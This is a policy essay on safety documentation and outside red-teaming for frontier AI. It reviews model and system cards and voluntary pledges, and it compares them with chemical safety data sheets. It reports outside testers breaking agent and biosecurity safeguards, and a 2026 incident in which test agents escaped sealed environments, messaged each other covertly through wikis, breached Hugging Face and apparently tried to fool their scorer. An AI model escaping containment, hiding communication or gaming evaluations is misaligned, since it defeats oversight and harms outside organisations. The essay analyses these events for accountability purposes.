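# Safety datasheets and outside red-teaming access for frontier AI models

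## What the two proposals ask of AI developers

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Two linked proposals concern what these companies owe the public when they build a new model. The first is that they should publish a structured safety document for each model, with fixed fields for its hazards, the tests run on it, its safeguards and the remaining risks. The second is that they should give people outside the company enough access to attack the model properly.

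The two proposals depend on each other. In a safety document, a developer makes claims, for instance that a model gives no useful help to someone planning an attack. Readers who have only the document must take the developer's word for this, while outsiders with access can test it by asking the model for such help. Access alone is not much better, because testers have no stated claim to check and the public has no regular place to read their findings. The UK government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023), a menu of practices that officials compiled before that year's AI Safety Summit, already combined the two proposals. It recommended outside evaluation to verify developers' claims and suggested that developers report at release who tested the model, how independent the testers were and how much access they had.

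"Safety datasheet" is a label for a family of proposals, and no established standard for AI models has that name. The proposals grew out of the model cards and system cards that developers already publish, and the documents they describe resemble the safety data sheets that accompany hazardous chemicals. The family includes the UK list and *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022). *Actionable Guidance* offers advice for users of the US standards agency's voluntary AI risk framework and recommends that developers report risk factors, including those that could lead to catastrophe. The proposals overlap a good deal, but documents based on different proposals can't be compared field by field.

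### Red-teaming, evaluation and audit

People in the field use these three words loosely. OpenAI acknowledged in its *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety report released with the model in 2023, that "red team" causes confusion, and said it was working towards clearer terms. An example with one model and one risk can show how the three differ. Suppose a frontier developer has trained a general-purpose chat model and wants to know whether it could help someone without specialist training make a biological weapon.

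Red-teaming is open-ended adversarial testing, in which people or programs try to make a model fail or cause harm. Here the developer might invite a dozen biologists and give them no script. They try different framings and pursue the ones that start to work. For each failure, their report describes which approach got past the model's refusals, what the model then disclosed, and how much an expert thinks it would matter in a real laboratory. If they find nothing, the result is hard to interpret, since it depends on who was looking and for how long. OpenAI engaged more than 50 outside experts for GPT-4, in fields from chemistry to law. It acknowledged that most had ties to English-speaking Western countries and that this probably shaped which risks they probed.

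An evaluation is a defined test of a capability or behaviour that is run the same way each time and produces a numerical score. For the same risk, it might be a fixed set of questions on laboratory procedure with an answer key. The developer can compare the model's score with those of human experts or last year's model. The developer can also repeat the test on successive checkpoints (saved states of a model at different points in its training) to see how the score changes. But a fixed test covers only the dangers its designers thought of.

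Far more work goes into outside evaluation than into outside red-teaming. In 2024, the blog AI Lab Watch estimated that outside red-teaming involved roughly 10 hours per expert, while outside evaluation used test suites that specialists had spent about 10,000 hours developing. These are one blogger's round figures, and some red-teaming takes far longer, but they show why a company that has arranged outside red-teaming has not also provided outside evaluation by doing so.

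In an audit, outsiders use non-public evidence to check a developer's claims and practices against a standard. The auditors in this example would not need to question the model. They would ask for the evidence behind the developer's published sentence about biological risk: the biologists' full transcripts, all the test scores, including the unfavorable ones, and the record of who approved the release and why. They would then report whether the evidence supports the sentence and whether the company followed its own rules. Usage of "audit" varies too. AI Lab Watch, for example, counts outside tests for dangerous capabilities as one kind of audit.

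A developer's own staff can do red-teaming and evaluation. An outside evaluator is a person or organization that tests a developer's models or reviews its safety work but is not employed by the developer. An embedded evaluator is an outside evaluator who works inside the company with access to internal systems and staff.

What these testers can find depends on the access the developer gives them. With black-box access, they send inputs and read outputs, as a customer would. With white-box access, they can see or change the model's internals. They may also get a helpful-only model, a version without refusal training, which lets them measure what the model can do without its safeguards. Testers also need to draw out the model's full capability through prompting, tools or further training, which is called elicitation. A low score after weak elicitation is little evidence that the model lacks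 a capability. AI Lab Watch argues that if testers fail to extract dangerous help, their failure is better evidence that the public will also fail when the testers had deeper access than the public has.

A careful report therefore gives results from both before and after the developer applies its safeguards, known as pre-mitigation and post-mitigation results. OpenAI did a version of this for GPT-4 by comparing an early model that had minimal safety measures with the one it launched. Outside groups testing Google DeepMind's Gemini 1.5 Pro could remove only some of the safeguards. They had black-box access to a February 2024 checkpoint for some weeks and could switch off the safety filters, according to the company's technical report, as quoted by a commenter on the AI Lab Watch post. But the model still had its safety training, according to the blog.

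Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company, often before public release or without one. A document published only at release comes too late to cover that use. Redaction is the removal of passages from a report before publication, at the developer's request or for safety. A safe harbour is a promise or law that protects good-faith researchers from account bans and legal action. It mainly matters to people who test a model without an invitation.

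### From datasheets to system cards

The idea of safety datasheets began with datasets. In the electronics industry, every component, even a capacitor, comes with a datasheet that lists its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed the same for the datasets developers use to train and test models. Its questions cover why a dataset was made, what it contains, how people collected and cleaned the data, and how it will be distributed and maintained. Gebru and colleagues worded the questions to discourage yes-or-no answers. They opposed automating the process because they wanted a dataset's makers to reflect while they could still change it.

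One weakness of the analogy is that component datasheets rely on international standards that specify the tests, while datasets had nothing similar. Gebru and colleagues acknowledged this limit, writing that a datasheet is not meant to verify or prove what a dataset contains.

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) extended documentation from data to trained models. They had in mind cases like commercial face recognition, where the public learned of systematic errors only after the products were in use. A model card is a one- to two-page record with nine sections, ranging from basic details and intended use to ethical considerations and caveats. Its central content is performance figures broken down by group, since a good average can hide a bad result for some people.

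The researchers give two worked examples, each a model with a single job. One detects smiles in photographs. Its card shows that when the model labels someone as smiling, it is wrong much more often for older men than for other groups. The other model scores the toxicity of online comments. An early version did badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and a later one did better. The researchers took this as a reason to issue a new card with each release.

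IBM researchers had posted a broader scheme, *FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2018), two months earlier. They reasoned that safe components can add up to an unsafe system, so their scheme covered the whole AI service a customer buys, which may combine several models. They added security and lineage (the history of versions, data and retraining) to the list of topics, and they wanted a record that let suppliers add test results but never delete them. They modeled the scheme on the supplier's declaration of conformity, a document used in telecommunications and transport in which the supplier itself runs the tests and vouches for the product.

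The two groups disagreed about how to make the documents trustworthy. Arnold and colleagues recognised that a supplier free to choose its own metrics may choose flattering ones. They proposed specifying each metric so precisely that customers could reproduce the result, which would avoid what they called the "onerous requirement" of third-party testing. They expected outside certification to come later, if at all, and mostly for the highest-stakes uses. Mitchell and colleagues doubted that anyone could soon standardise cards tightly enough to prevent misleading ones. They wrote that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever writes it. Their paper, which gave the datasheet proposal its best-known form, also briefly anticipated the proposal for outside red-teaming, in a sentence naming third-party auditing and adversarial testing among the tools that should accompany cards.

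For frontier models, Mitchell and colleagues have the stronger argument so far. IBM's remedy needs agreed tests so that customers can reproduce the measurements, but in 2023 the UK government noted that no accepted evaluation method yet existed for many relevant properties of models.

Model cards have spread widely. *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) reports that the papers on datasheets and model cards have each drawn more than 2,000 citations, and that Hugging Face, a large platform for sharing models, has adopted the cards. It also reports that such documents are often inconsistent or incomplete and that organisations lack incentives to write them. *MetaGAI* (2026) cites an analysis of a large number of model cards in which the sections on evaluation and limitations were often missing or unfinished. Readers assessing safety need those sections most, and providing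 a template did not ensure that developers completed them.

System cards came next, with Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022), which presented a pilot card for the system that ranks posts in the Instagram feed. Meta argued that the same image classifier may remove harmful posts in one product and recommend posts in another, so a card about the classifier alone gives an incomplete picture. Meta wanted non-experts to be able to read the cards. It also noted that too much detail about how a system works can help attackers, a problem that system cards have faced ever since. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) credits Meta with formalising the concept of system cards.

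OpenAI borrowed the name for GPT-4 but applied it to a long account of dangers and countermeasures. The term now usually means the longer safety report that developers publish when they release a model. A reader could learn most of what mattered about the smile detector from a card listing a few intended uses and a few error rates. GPT-4 needed a different kind of document because it had no such list of uses. OpenAI's card covers twelve areas of risk, including privacy, cybersecurity, weapons proliferation and economic effects. For most of these, an error rate by age or sex is irrelevant, because the danger often lies in the model doing well at something it should not do.

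A two-page card is also too short to cover all the safeguards and testing. Much of the protection sat outside the model, in usage policies, access controls and monitoring for abuse, so OpenAI often analysed the whole system rather than the model alone. Some of the evidence could come only from people deliberately looking for harmful behaviour. Besides the expert red-teamers, the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose evaluation team later became METR, ran a preliminary test of whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources on its own, and concluded that it probably could not yet.

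### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

Governments soon asked companies to commit to both safety reporting and red-teaming. In July 2023, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed to the voluntary commitments that accompany the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). They promised to publish reports on their systems' capabilities, limitations and areas of appropriate and inappropriate use, according to a summary by CDIA, a trade association. They also promised internal and external red-teaming, according to the law firm WilmerHale's digest, *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023).

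An article on the legal site JD Supra points out that the promises were non-binding and applied only to generative models more powerful than the industry frontier at the time, which left out models already on sale. The promises also called for "red-teaming", which a company could do without ever submitting to a standardised outside test. In 2024 AI Lab Watch found that several signatories reported outside red-teaming, but it could identify only one recent case in which a company had given an outside evaluator access before release, when Google DeepMind shared models with the UK's AI Safety Institute.

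The UK government published *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on 21 May 2024. Sixteen companies had signed, and further organisations had joined by February 2025. In the text that the Emerging Technology Observatory reproduces, the signatories again promised internal and external red-teaming, this time for "severe and novel threats". They also agreed to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the following summit in France. Such a framework sets out a company's general policy for managing severe risks across its models, so readers still need a separate document to learn what testers found in a particular model.

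The Seoul text also contains an exception relevant to both proposals. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, companies may withhold information from the public if releasing it would increase risk or would reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit for society. They should still give more detail to "trusted actors" such as governments. The exception is reasonable, since a full account of how biologists got past a model's refusals would help someone trying to misuse the model. But the company, which has the most to lose from disclosure, makes the first judgement about what to withhold.

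## The arguments for publishing and for outside testing

The exception in the Seoul text lets each company decide what to disclose. The argument for taking some of those decisions away from companies has five premises. First, developers know more about their models than the people who bear the risk. Second, competition gives developers reasons to test too little and report selectively. Third, datasheets with fixed fields let readers check and compare developers' claims. Fourth, outsiders find failures that a company's own staff miss. Fifth, the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. Someone could accept most of these premises and still reject the proposals, for instance because they think outside testers add little to the work of a good internal team.

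### What developers know

The people who would suffer from a failure do not have the developer's training records, internal test results or logs of what its models did inside the company. They also lack the skill to interpret them, since most expertise in frontier AI safety is within the companies. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) makes this point about expertise in support of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress.

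On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent (a model that uses software tools to carry out long tasks without step-by-step direction) had broken into its systems. According to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent* (2026), the company used AI to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events but could not identify the model behind it. The attack came from models that OpenAI had meant to keep in a sealed test environment.

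A sceptic can reply that OpenAI did not know this either. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, drew on a conference talk by OpenAI to report that the company found out when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some exposed credentials. Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the attacker had used them. So developers may have less hidden knowledge than the premise assumes, and a datasheet can't reveal dangers that its writers have not noticed. But once OpenAI looked, it could trace the events back to May in its own records, which Hugging Face had no way to do. The premise only requires that developers hold the evidence, whether or not they have understood it.

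### Why a developer might test too little

METR, whose team tested GPT-4, bases its case for independent assessment on incentives. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* summarises its argument that AI companies gain from building ever more capable systems. Testing takes time that a rival may not spend, and a published bad result can drive customers away.

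The events before the Hugging Face breach are consistent with this account. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that an internal OpenAI team noticed in late May that models had used a software flaw to reach the open internet. OpenAI let the work continue, according to *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). It later conceded that "some early signals" could have led it to respond sooner. This is weak evidence about competition, though, because a busy team can underrate a warning without thinking about its rivals.

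One counterargument is that the market also punishes carelessness. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, John Strand, who owns the firm Black Hills Information Security, calls models going rogue "an actual business risk". He was welcoming outside oversight, but his point also suggests that a sensible company would test thoroughly anyway. However, some of the harm falls on others. Hugging Face had to rebuild compromised machines and ask its users to replace their access tokens. Customers also can't respond to failures they don't hear about. In The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat from Virginia, said he believed the breach was unprecedented but could not be sure, because reporting such incidents is still voluntary.

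A duty to publish could also make testing worse, because a company that runs no test for a hazard has no bad result to report. According to a summary on PulseAugur, METR acknowledged in its 2025 proposals on what companies should share that disclosure may encourage developers to avoid discovering risks. This is a serious problem for a publishing rule on its own and a good reason to combine publishing with outside testing, since an outsider can run the test that the company preferred to skip.

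### What fixed fields can and cannot compare

The forum essay *Toward a public science of model behavior* uses the history of machine learning to argue for shared measures. ImageNet, a public image collection from 2009, let researchers compare image classifier designs fairly. Public coding tests such as SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench now let independent groups check developers' claims about their models' abilities.

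Evaluators said in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, a story by the US broadcaster NPR published by KPBS, that no standard governs what their reports include or omit. Conrad Stosz, head of governance at the research nonprofit Transluce, called transparency "quite poor overall right now".

Some evaluators have started to fill the gap with a voluntary form called AEF-1, which asks about test conditions and conflicts of interest. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, used it to disclose that it had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model. OpenAI had agreed to five, and the standard lists 20 or more as often necessary for an independent evaluation. Readers would have seen only the results if the form had no field for testing time.

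Anka Reuel, a doctoral candidate at Stanford who studies AI evaluation, gives a reason to doubt that scores will become comparable in the same way. She told NPR that researchers have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI systems well, and that each step from a single model to a product or a group of agents adds sources of variation. Two companies could enter the same number in the same field and mean different things by it. Her objection seems right for scores at present. It applies much less to fields that record which version the testers used, how long they had and which safeguards were switched off, because anyone involved can state these facts without a settled science of measurement.

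### What outsiders found in OpenAI's products

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States and the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in Britain are government bodies that test models under voluntary agreements with developers. Both worked on OpenAI products in 2025, and OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives the fullest account of the results.

CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. Its team had early access to learn how the system worked and later tested the released version. They found two previously unknown security flaws. In some circumstances, a skilled attacker could have used them to take control of the computers the agent could reach in that session and to impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. The testers at first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless,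 but they later found a way past those protections that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of receiving the report.

UK AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. It produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product, and to others by changing how it enforced its policies or further training the programs that screen for dangerous content. It then gave UK AISI the strengthened version to test again. According to OpenAI, UK AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger by the end, and general methods for evading them had become hard to develop without setting off many warnings.

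OpenAI wrote this account and chose what to include, though UK AISI publicly welcomed its publication. UK AISI also had help that no criminal would get, including helpful-only models, unreleased safeguard prototypes and exemption from account bans. OpenAI noted that attackers without such access would find some of the failures much harder to discover, so a count of a dozen reports overstates the danger to the public. The CAISI result is better evidence for the premise, because CAISI's team broke a product that OpenAI's staff had already tested and that was already on sale.

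More recent work supports the same conclusion. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own internal agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October it reported similar findings at OpenAI, after three weeks' work by one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI. Critics can say that a company's own staff might have found the same flaws if given three free weeks and instructions to break things, and nobody has run that comparison. The cases do show that skilled outsiders keep finding flaws in systems whose builders had good reason to look for them first.

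### The Hugging Face breach

In the summer of 2026, agents from several developers got into real computer systems during testing. The Hugging Face case is the largest and has the fullest public record.

According to Willison's timeline, OpenAI began training an unreleased model on 7 May. Within days, agents were leaving each other messages in an internal software store, and by 26 May some had reached the internet. In early July their activity overloaded the store. OpenAI deleted the messages, cancelled the compromised credentials and repaired the flaw. On 8 July it began a new round of cybersecurity tests, with some safeguards disabled to measure the models' full capability.

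About 1,200 agents in those tests were supposed to work in isolation but found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July, and roughly 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two of the investigators work for METR and the third for Redwood. An unreleased research model did most of the work. In his own summary, Greenblatt (2026) put the share of GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, at roughly 5%.

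The public learned of all this in stages. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI had acknowledged its part by 22 July, when the Washington Examiner published *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI later added that agents had also used exposed credentials to enter accounts on four other services. At a security conference in early August, it presented a timeline going back to May. OpenAI's technical report and the outside investigation were both published on 26 August.

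Other parts came out through the press. Reuters and Axios reported that an agent had exploited a weakness in a customer's environment at Modal Labs, a hosting company. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, then called for a congressional investigation. Reuters also found that OpenAI's agents had used a German-language wiki and more than ten other websites for unauthorised messages, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face hack by rogue AI agents*. In a letter to OpenAI on 9 September, Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) asked how the company had failed to notice nearly 20,000 such messages over several weeks. He also cited an OpenAI employee's remark to *Time* that "related incidents have been happening for a while" inside the company.

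Anthropic also disclosed that its Claude models had reached the internet from supposedly sealed tests and entered outside organisations' systems, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. By 10 September, Meta had reported breaches by its own agents too.

The outside investigators changed the public understanding of why the July attack happened. OpenAI first said the agents were trying to steal the answers to the cybersecurity test. Wijk and colleagues read the agents' messages and recorded reasoning and concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. Many of the agents had tasks that OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible. If the investigators are right, locking the answers away would not have removed the reason for the attack.

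The record on self-reporting is mixed. All three developers disclosed serious failures, and OpenAI published its own missed warnings, so companies do not always hide bad news. But OpenAI gave its public account of the May events only after a victim had gone to the FBI and the public. Nobody outside the company can say whether it would have disclosed them otherwise, and the cases that became public are probably the ones that affected an outside organisation.

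The breach supports much less strongly the argument that outside red-teaming before release prevents harm. The main model was for internal use only, so a document published at release would not have covered it. OpenAI's staff noticed the escape in May and Hugging Face's security team caught the intrusion in July, both before the outside evaluators arrived. The missing safeguard in May was a duty to record the warning and show it to someone with the power or the motive to object.

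### METR's call for root-cause investigations

On 28 July, METR proposed that companies log incidents in which agents act against their developers' intentions and investigate the most serious ones in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants independent researchers to lead those investigations or at least review them closely. Two months earlier, its *Frontier Risk Report* documented 44 incidents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, including escapes from test environments, invented results and attempts to hide what agents had done.

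An investigation would first establish which models acted, which safeguards were on, whether agents deceived people or worked together, and whether they would have gone further in other circumstances. It would then look for the cause, asking whether particular training runs had rewarded the behaviour and whether the company's planned fix would deal with that. Investigators would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar episodes. METR also suggested retraining experiments that leave out part of the data to see whether the behaviour disappears. It expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, with a narrower one first to give the public the basic facts.

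A log of bad actions would not be enough, because the same action can have different causes. The forum post *If we had a misalignment warning shot* notes that when researchers have investigated alarming model behaviour, they have mostly found benign explanations. A model that breaks a rule because its instructions were confusing needs a different remedy from one that breaks it knowingly.

The August investigation fell well short of METR's proposal. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) reports that it lasted six days on site, on terms that OpenAI set, and did not determine when OpenAI became aware of the agents' behaviour. Senator Josh Hawley, who opened a Senate inquiry in September, complained that the investigators could not query the main model. Two legal experts quoted by Common Dreams wrote that no US government agency has both the mandate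 and the expertise to investigate such an incident, and called for a federal body that could compel documents and testimony.

### Whether the gain exceeds the cost

Politicians worry most about lost time. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, senators split over whether slowing AI would give China the lead (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Outside testing need not always delay releases, since UK AISI worked alongside OpenAI's engineers for months while releases went ahead. But a 20-day evaluation of a finished model could delay its release by four working weeks, which matters to a company in a close race. Publishing an incident log does not delay any release.

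A shortage of people may limit outside testing more than a shortage of time. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, told NPR that the field has a few dozen organisations worldwide. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, but its chief executive, Beth Barnes, says it has struggled to hire enough researchers.

Outside testing also carries risks. OpenAI disclosed that models from its own and another laboratory exceeded the permitted scope of a UK AISI cybersecurity evaluation that began on 25 July. METR reported two security incidents of its own in 2026, including the theft of a key for public models, though it believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. Each new organisation with access to an unreleased model is another place from which someone could steal the model or the model could cause trouble.

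The benefits are that testers help close flaws before criminals find them, and that there is a better chance of learning from accidents. The Fortune article adds insurance, which hardly exists for frontier AI because insurers have no trusted outside assessment to base prices on. Nobody has measured the benefits and drawbacks in the same units. The premise is easiest to defend for recording and publishing incidents, because that burden looks small compared with the harm from a breach like July's. It is harder to defend for long outside tests of every model, because there are too few people to do them well.

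### Paperwork, false reassurance and small firms

One of three objections to the programme as a whole is that reporting turns into paperwork. Miranda Bogen, who directs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, comes close to this view in Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026). She said the state laws that pass mostly require each company to write its own safety plan and follow it. A company can comply with an undemanding plan and still be unsafe. The neglected evaluation sections in model cards suggest that voluntary templates have a similar problem.

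Her criticism is strong against documents that record intentions but weaker against those that record events. An entry stating that on 26 May agents reached the internet from a sealed environment would have been hard to ignore, particularly if an outsider could compare it with the logs. Chris Painter, METR's president, asked for this kind of disclosure at the September hearing, urging companies and the government to share more about incidents and how well safeguards work (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*).

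Another objection is that a published pass gives false reassurance. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) makes this case against a November announcement that four outside groups would assess OpenAI's models and safeguards. OpenAI can withhold information from some of the groups and choose which staff they meet, so the magazine doubts that the assessment is independent. When Anthropic gave METR employee-level access in October, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argued that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory. He said they would report real findings from the areas they had time to reach, but called the rest "sampling error dressed up as assurance".

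Krell nonetheless said he would rather have the six than not. Stosz regards evaluation results as among the best evidence available on whether models are safe, but admits that nobody can easily say when there has been enough testing. The August report also shows that outside work need not reassure anyone. Wijk and colleagues listed what they had not examined, and members of Congress used those gaps to demand more from OpenAI. But that report described a disaster. A favourable result is more likely to mislead, because a clean test proves little and few readers look for the limits of good news. A datasheet would have to put those limits next to the result, and even then a press release could leave them out.

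The last objection concerns smaller firms, and investors in start-ups have pressed it hardest. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argued that SB 1047, a Californian bill on the safety of large models, would burden new companies. Large developers can afford the fixed costs of documents, lawyers and visiting evaluators, and a rule that every firm must meet may protect them from competitors. OpenAI's own call in September for "mandatory national AI safety requirements" has not reassured these critics.

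Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, sees the opposite imbalance. He told reporters that a corner shop must satisfy safety rules to sell a hot sandwich, while OpenAI can run thousands of agents with no licence or oversight. The usual answer to the worry about start-ups is to apply the duties only to frontier developers, which are few and mostly rich. That protects start-ups that build on someone else's model, but it doesn't cover some of the threats that concern Bogen, such as attacks on schools and hospitals that involve less advanced systems.

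An exemption also does not help a new company that reaches the frontier. The company would have to find qualified evaluators in a field of a few dozen organisations, several of which already work for its largest competitors. If the law required an outside test before release and no tester was free, the new company would have to wait while established companies used their existing arrangements. Public testing bodies such as UK AISI could reduce that advantage if they reserved capacity for new entrants.

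## What other industries require: chemical safety sheets, security testing and audits

Chemical manufacturers have worked for decades under a duty like the one that worries small AI firms. In the United States, a company that makes a single hazardous cleaning fluid must describe the fluid's dangers under the same 16 headings as a multinational. This document, the safety data sheet, is the closest existing equivalent to a safety datasheet for AI models. Outside red-teaming also has older precedents in boiler inspections, company audits, bank examinations and security tests in which people break into computer systems with the owner's permission.

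### How a chemical safety data sheet works

The original rule from OSHA (1983), the US workplace safety regulator, required distributors of hazardous chemicals to give customers in manufacturing a "material safety data sheet". OSHA expected employers to use the information to plan protective measures, and workers to use it to protect themselves. The rule did not set a layout, and OSHA adopted the 16-section format only in 2012, nearly thirty years later. The new format let readers compare sheets section by section, but the information stayed largely the same, according to *Hazard Communication Standard*, an OSHA brief on the change.

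The 16 headings come from the Globally Harmonized System, a United Nations scheme for classifying and labelling chemicals. The European Union uses the same format. Sheets there must normally be in an official language of the country of sale, according to the European Chemicals Agency's *Guidance on the compilation of safety data sheets* (2020).

The current US rule, which OSHA (2024) revised to follow a newer edition of the UN scheme, makes the manufacturer or importer responsible for the sheet. That company must consider the full range of available scientific evidence on the chemical's hazards, but it doesn't have to run any tests. A company that blends chemicals may rely on its suppliers' sheets unless it knows, or with reasonable care should know, that they are wrong. If the writer finds no information for a sub-heading, they must say so on the sheet, so that readers don't mistake a blank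 for the absence of a hazard.

Distributors and employers receive the sheet with their first shipment, and again with the first shipment after an update. Employers must keep it where workers can reach it immediately during every shift. Workers' representatives and OSHA can ask for copies. The rule is meant to inform people who handle the chemical. It gives the general public no right to request copies, which is a large difference from the AI proposals.

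Whoever writes a safety sheet must add significant new information about a hazard, or about ways to protect against it, within three months of learning it. That deadline is reasonable for a solvent that has been on sale for fifty years, but it would be too slow for AI. If the three months had started with the warning that OpenAI missed in late May 2026, they would have ended in late August, about six weeks after the attack on Hugging Face.

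The rule on trade secrets is a more useful template. A manufacturer may leave a chemical's identity or exact concentration off the sheet if it can support the claim that the information is a trade secret. It must still describe the chemical's properties and effects, and state on the sheet that it is withholding information. If it withholds a concentration, it must give the narrowest range that fits, such as 1% to 5%, from a fixed list.

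In a medical emergency, the manufacturer must disclose the withheld information immediately if the doctor or other licensed professional treating the patient decides it is necessary for treatment. The manufacturer can ask for a confidentiality agreement only afterwards. In other cases, health professionals, workers and their representatives can apply in writing, explain a health need and agree to keep the information confidential. A company that refuses must reply within 30 days with its reasons and its evidence that the information is a trade secret. The applicant can then take the refusal to OSHA, which can cite the company for violating the rule. OSHA can also see the withheld information on request.

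The Seoul commitments also let AI companies withhold sensitive information, but they do not require a company to mark what it left out, answer a request by a deadline or face an appeal. There is also no counterpart to the treating doctor, and no rule obliged any developer to help Hugging Face's staff identify the model that had attacked them.

The UK's workplace regulator, HSE, warns in *Chemical safety data sheets* (2025) that a "safety data sheet is not a risk assessment" and tells users to make their own assessment with the sheet's help. A hazard is what a chemical can do, and the risk depends on how people use it. The same drum of solvent is a small risk in a ventilated store and a serious one in a closed room next to a heater. Similarly, an AI developer can't know how every hospital or bank will connect a model to its own systems. The case for dividing the work this way is weaker when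 a developer deploys a model internally, because the developer is then both manufacturer and employer and has to do the risk assessment itself.

### How often the sheets are wrong

Inspectors have found many safety data sheets missing or defective, although ECHA's guidance describes the sheets as a "well-accepted and effective method" of informing users. The first in a series of coordinated EU checks, reported in 2010, covered only language and format. Inspectors found 17% of 7,049 sheets non-compliant, and a further 1,825 required sheets were unavailable, according to SCHC's *ECHA Enforcement Forum Reports*, a poster from a professional society for chemical hazard communication. ECHA (2019) reported that inspectors in 29 countries examined 4,500 sheets in 2011 and 2012 and found defects in about half, including in the sections on hazards, ingredients and protective measures.

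A later check, in 2019, covered the data in six sections and found 33% of 3,134 sheets non-compliant. The most recent figure is 35% of more than 2,500 sheets from 28 countries, according to an ECHA announcement reproduced in Textination's *ECHA* (2024). The agency said compliance had improved since earlier projects, but the percentages alone can't confirm this because the inspectors looked for different things each time. The defects mostly involved the hazards of ingredients and the protective measures, according to the inspection company DEKRA's *Many Safety Data Sheets are Non-compliant* (2025).

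Some safety sheets omit or understate dangers that chemists have known about for decades. *Obstructing the Right to Know*, a study by the BlueGreen Alliance (a US coalition of unions and environmental groups) and its partner Clearya, reviewed more than 650 sheets and found inaccurate hazard warnings in 30%. Of 512 sheets for products with cancer-causing ingredients, 15% did not mention cancer in the hazard section. Of 372 sheets for products with ingredients that harm fertility or fetal development, 21% did not warn of that harm. One sheet described vinyl chloride, a known human carcinogen, only as an irritant.

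The coalition campaigns for stricter chemical regulation and did not sample all products at random, so 30% may not be the error rate for the whole market. But it chose easy cases. BlueGreen Alliance's *The Study* covered 100 chemicals for which at least three authoritative bodies had listed the same hazards, so a manufacturer could have looked up the correct answer. The coalition also asked OSHA to start enforcing the duty to keep sheets accurate and up to date, which suggests that a legal deadline had not been enough.

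Academic research also shows that the problem is old. *Accuracy, comprehensibility, and use of material safety data sheets* (2008) reviewed 24 studies spanning more than 15 years. Most of those that looked at accuracy found sheets that omitted some of the chemicals present, including known carcinogens and substances that cause serious allergies. Confidentiality is part of the reason. *Hazard Classification of Household Chemical Products in Korea* had to drop 34 of 267 cleaning and disinfecting products because their sheets did not identify the ingredients properly, and it says companies used confidentiality as an excuse.

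Even an accurate safety data sheet may be too hard for workers to understand. In *Safety Data Sheets as a Hazard Communication Tool*, Ho and Tenkate (2024) scored 45 Canadian sheets from 45 manufacturers with a standard checklist for health information. They rated 87% "not suitable" for readers with low literacy. The average reading level ranged from the middle of ninth grade to nearly fourteenth grade, depending on the formula, above the checklist's maximum of eighth grade. Ho and Tenkate did not test workers, but they cite an earlier study in which about 39% of 160 tradespeople found the sheets hard to understand, and another in which workers understood only 60% of the health and safety information.

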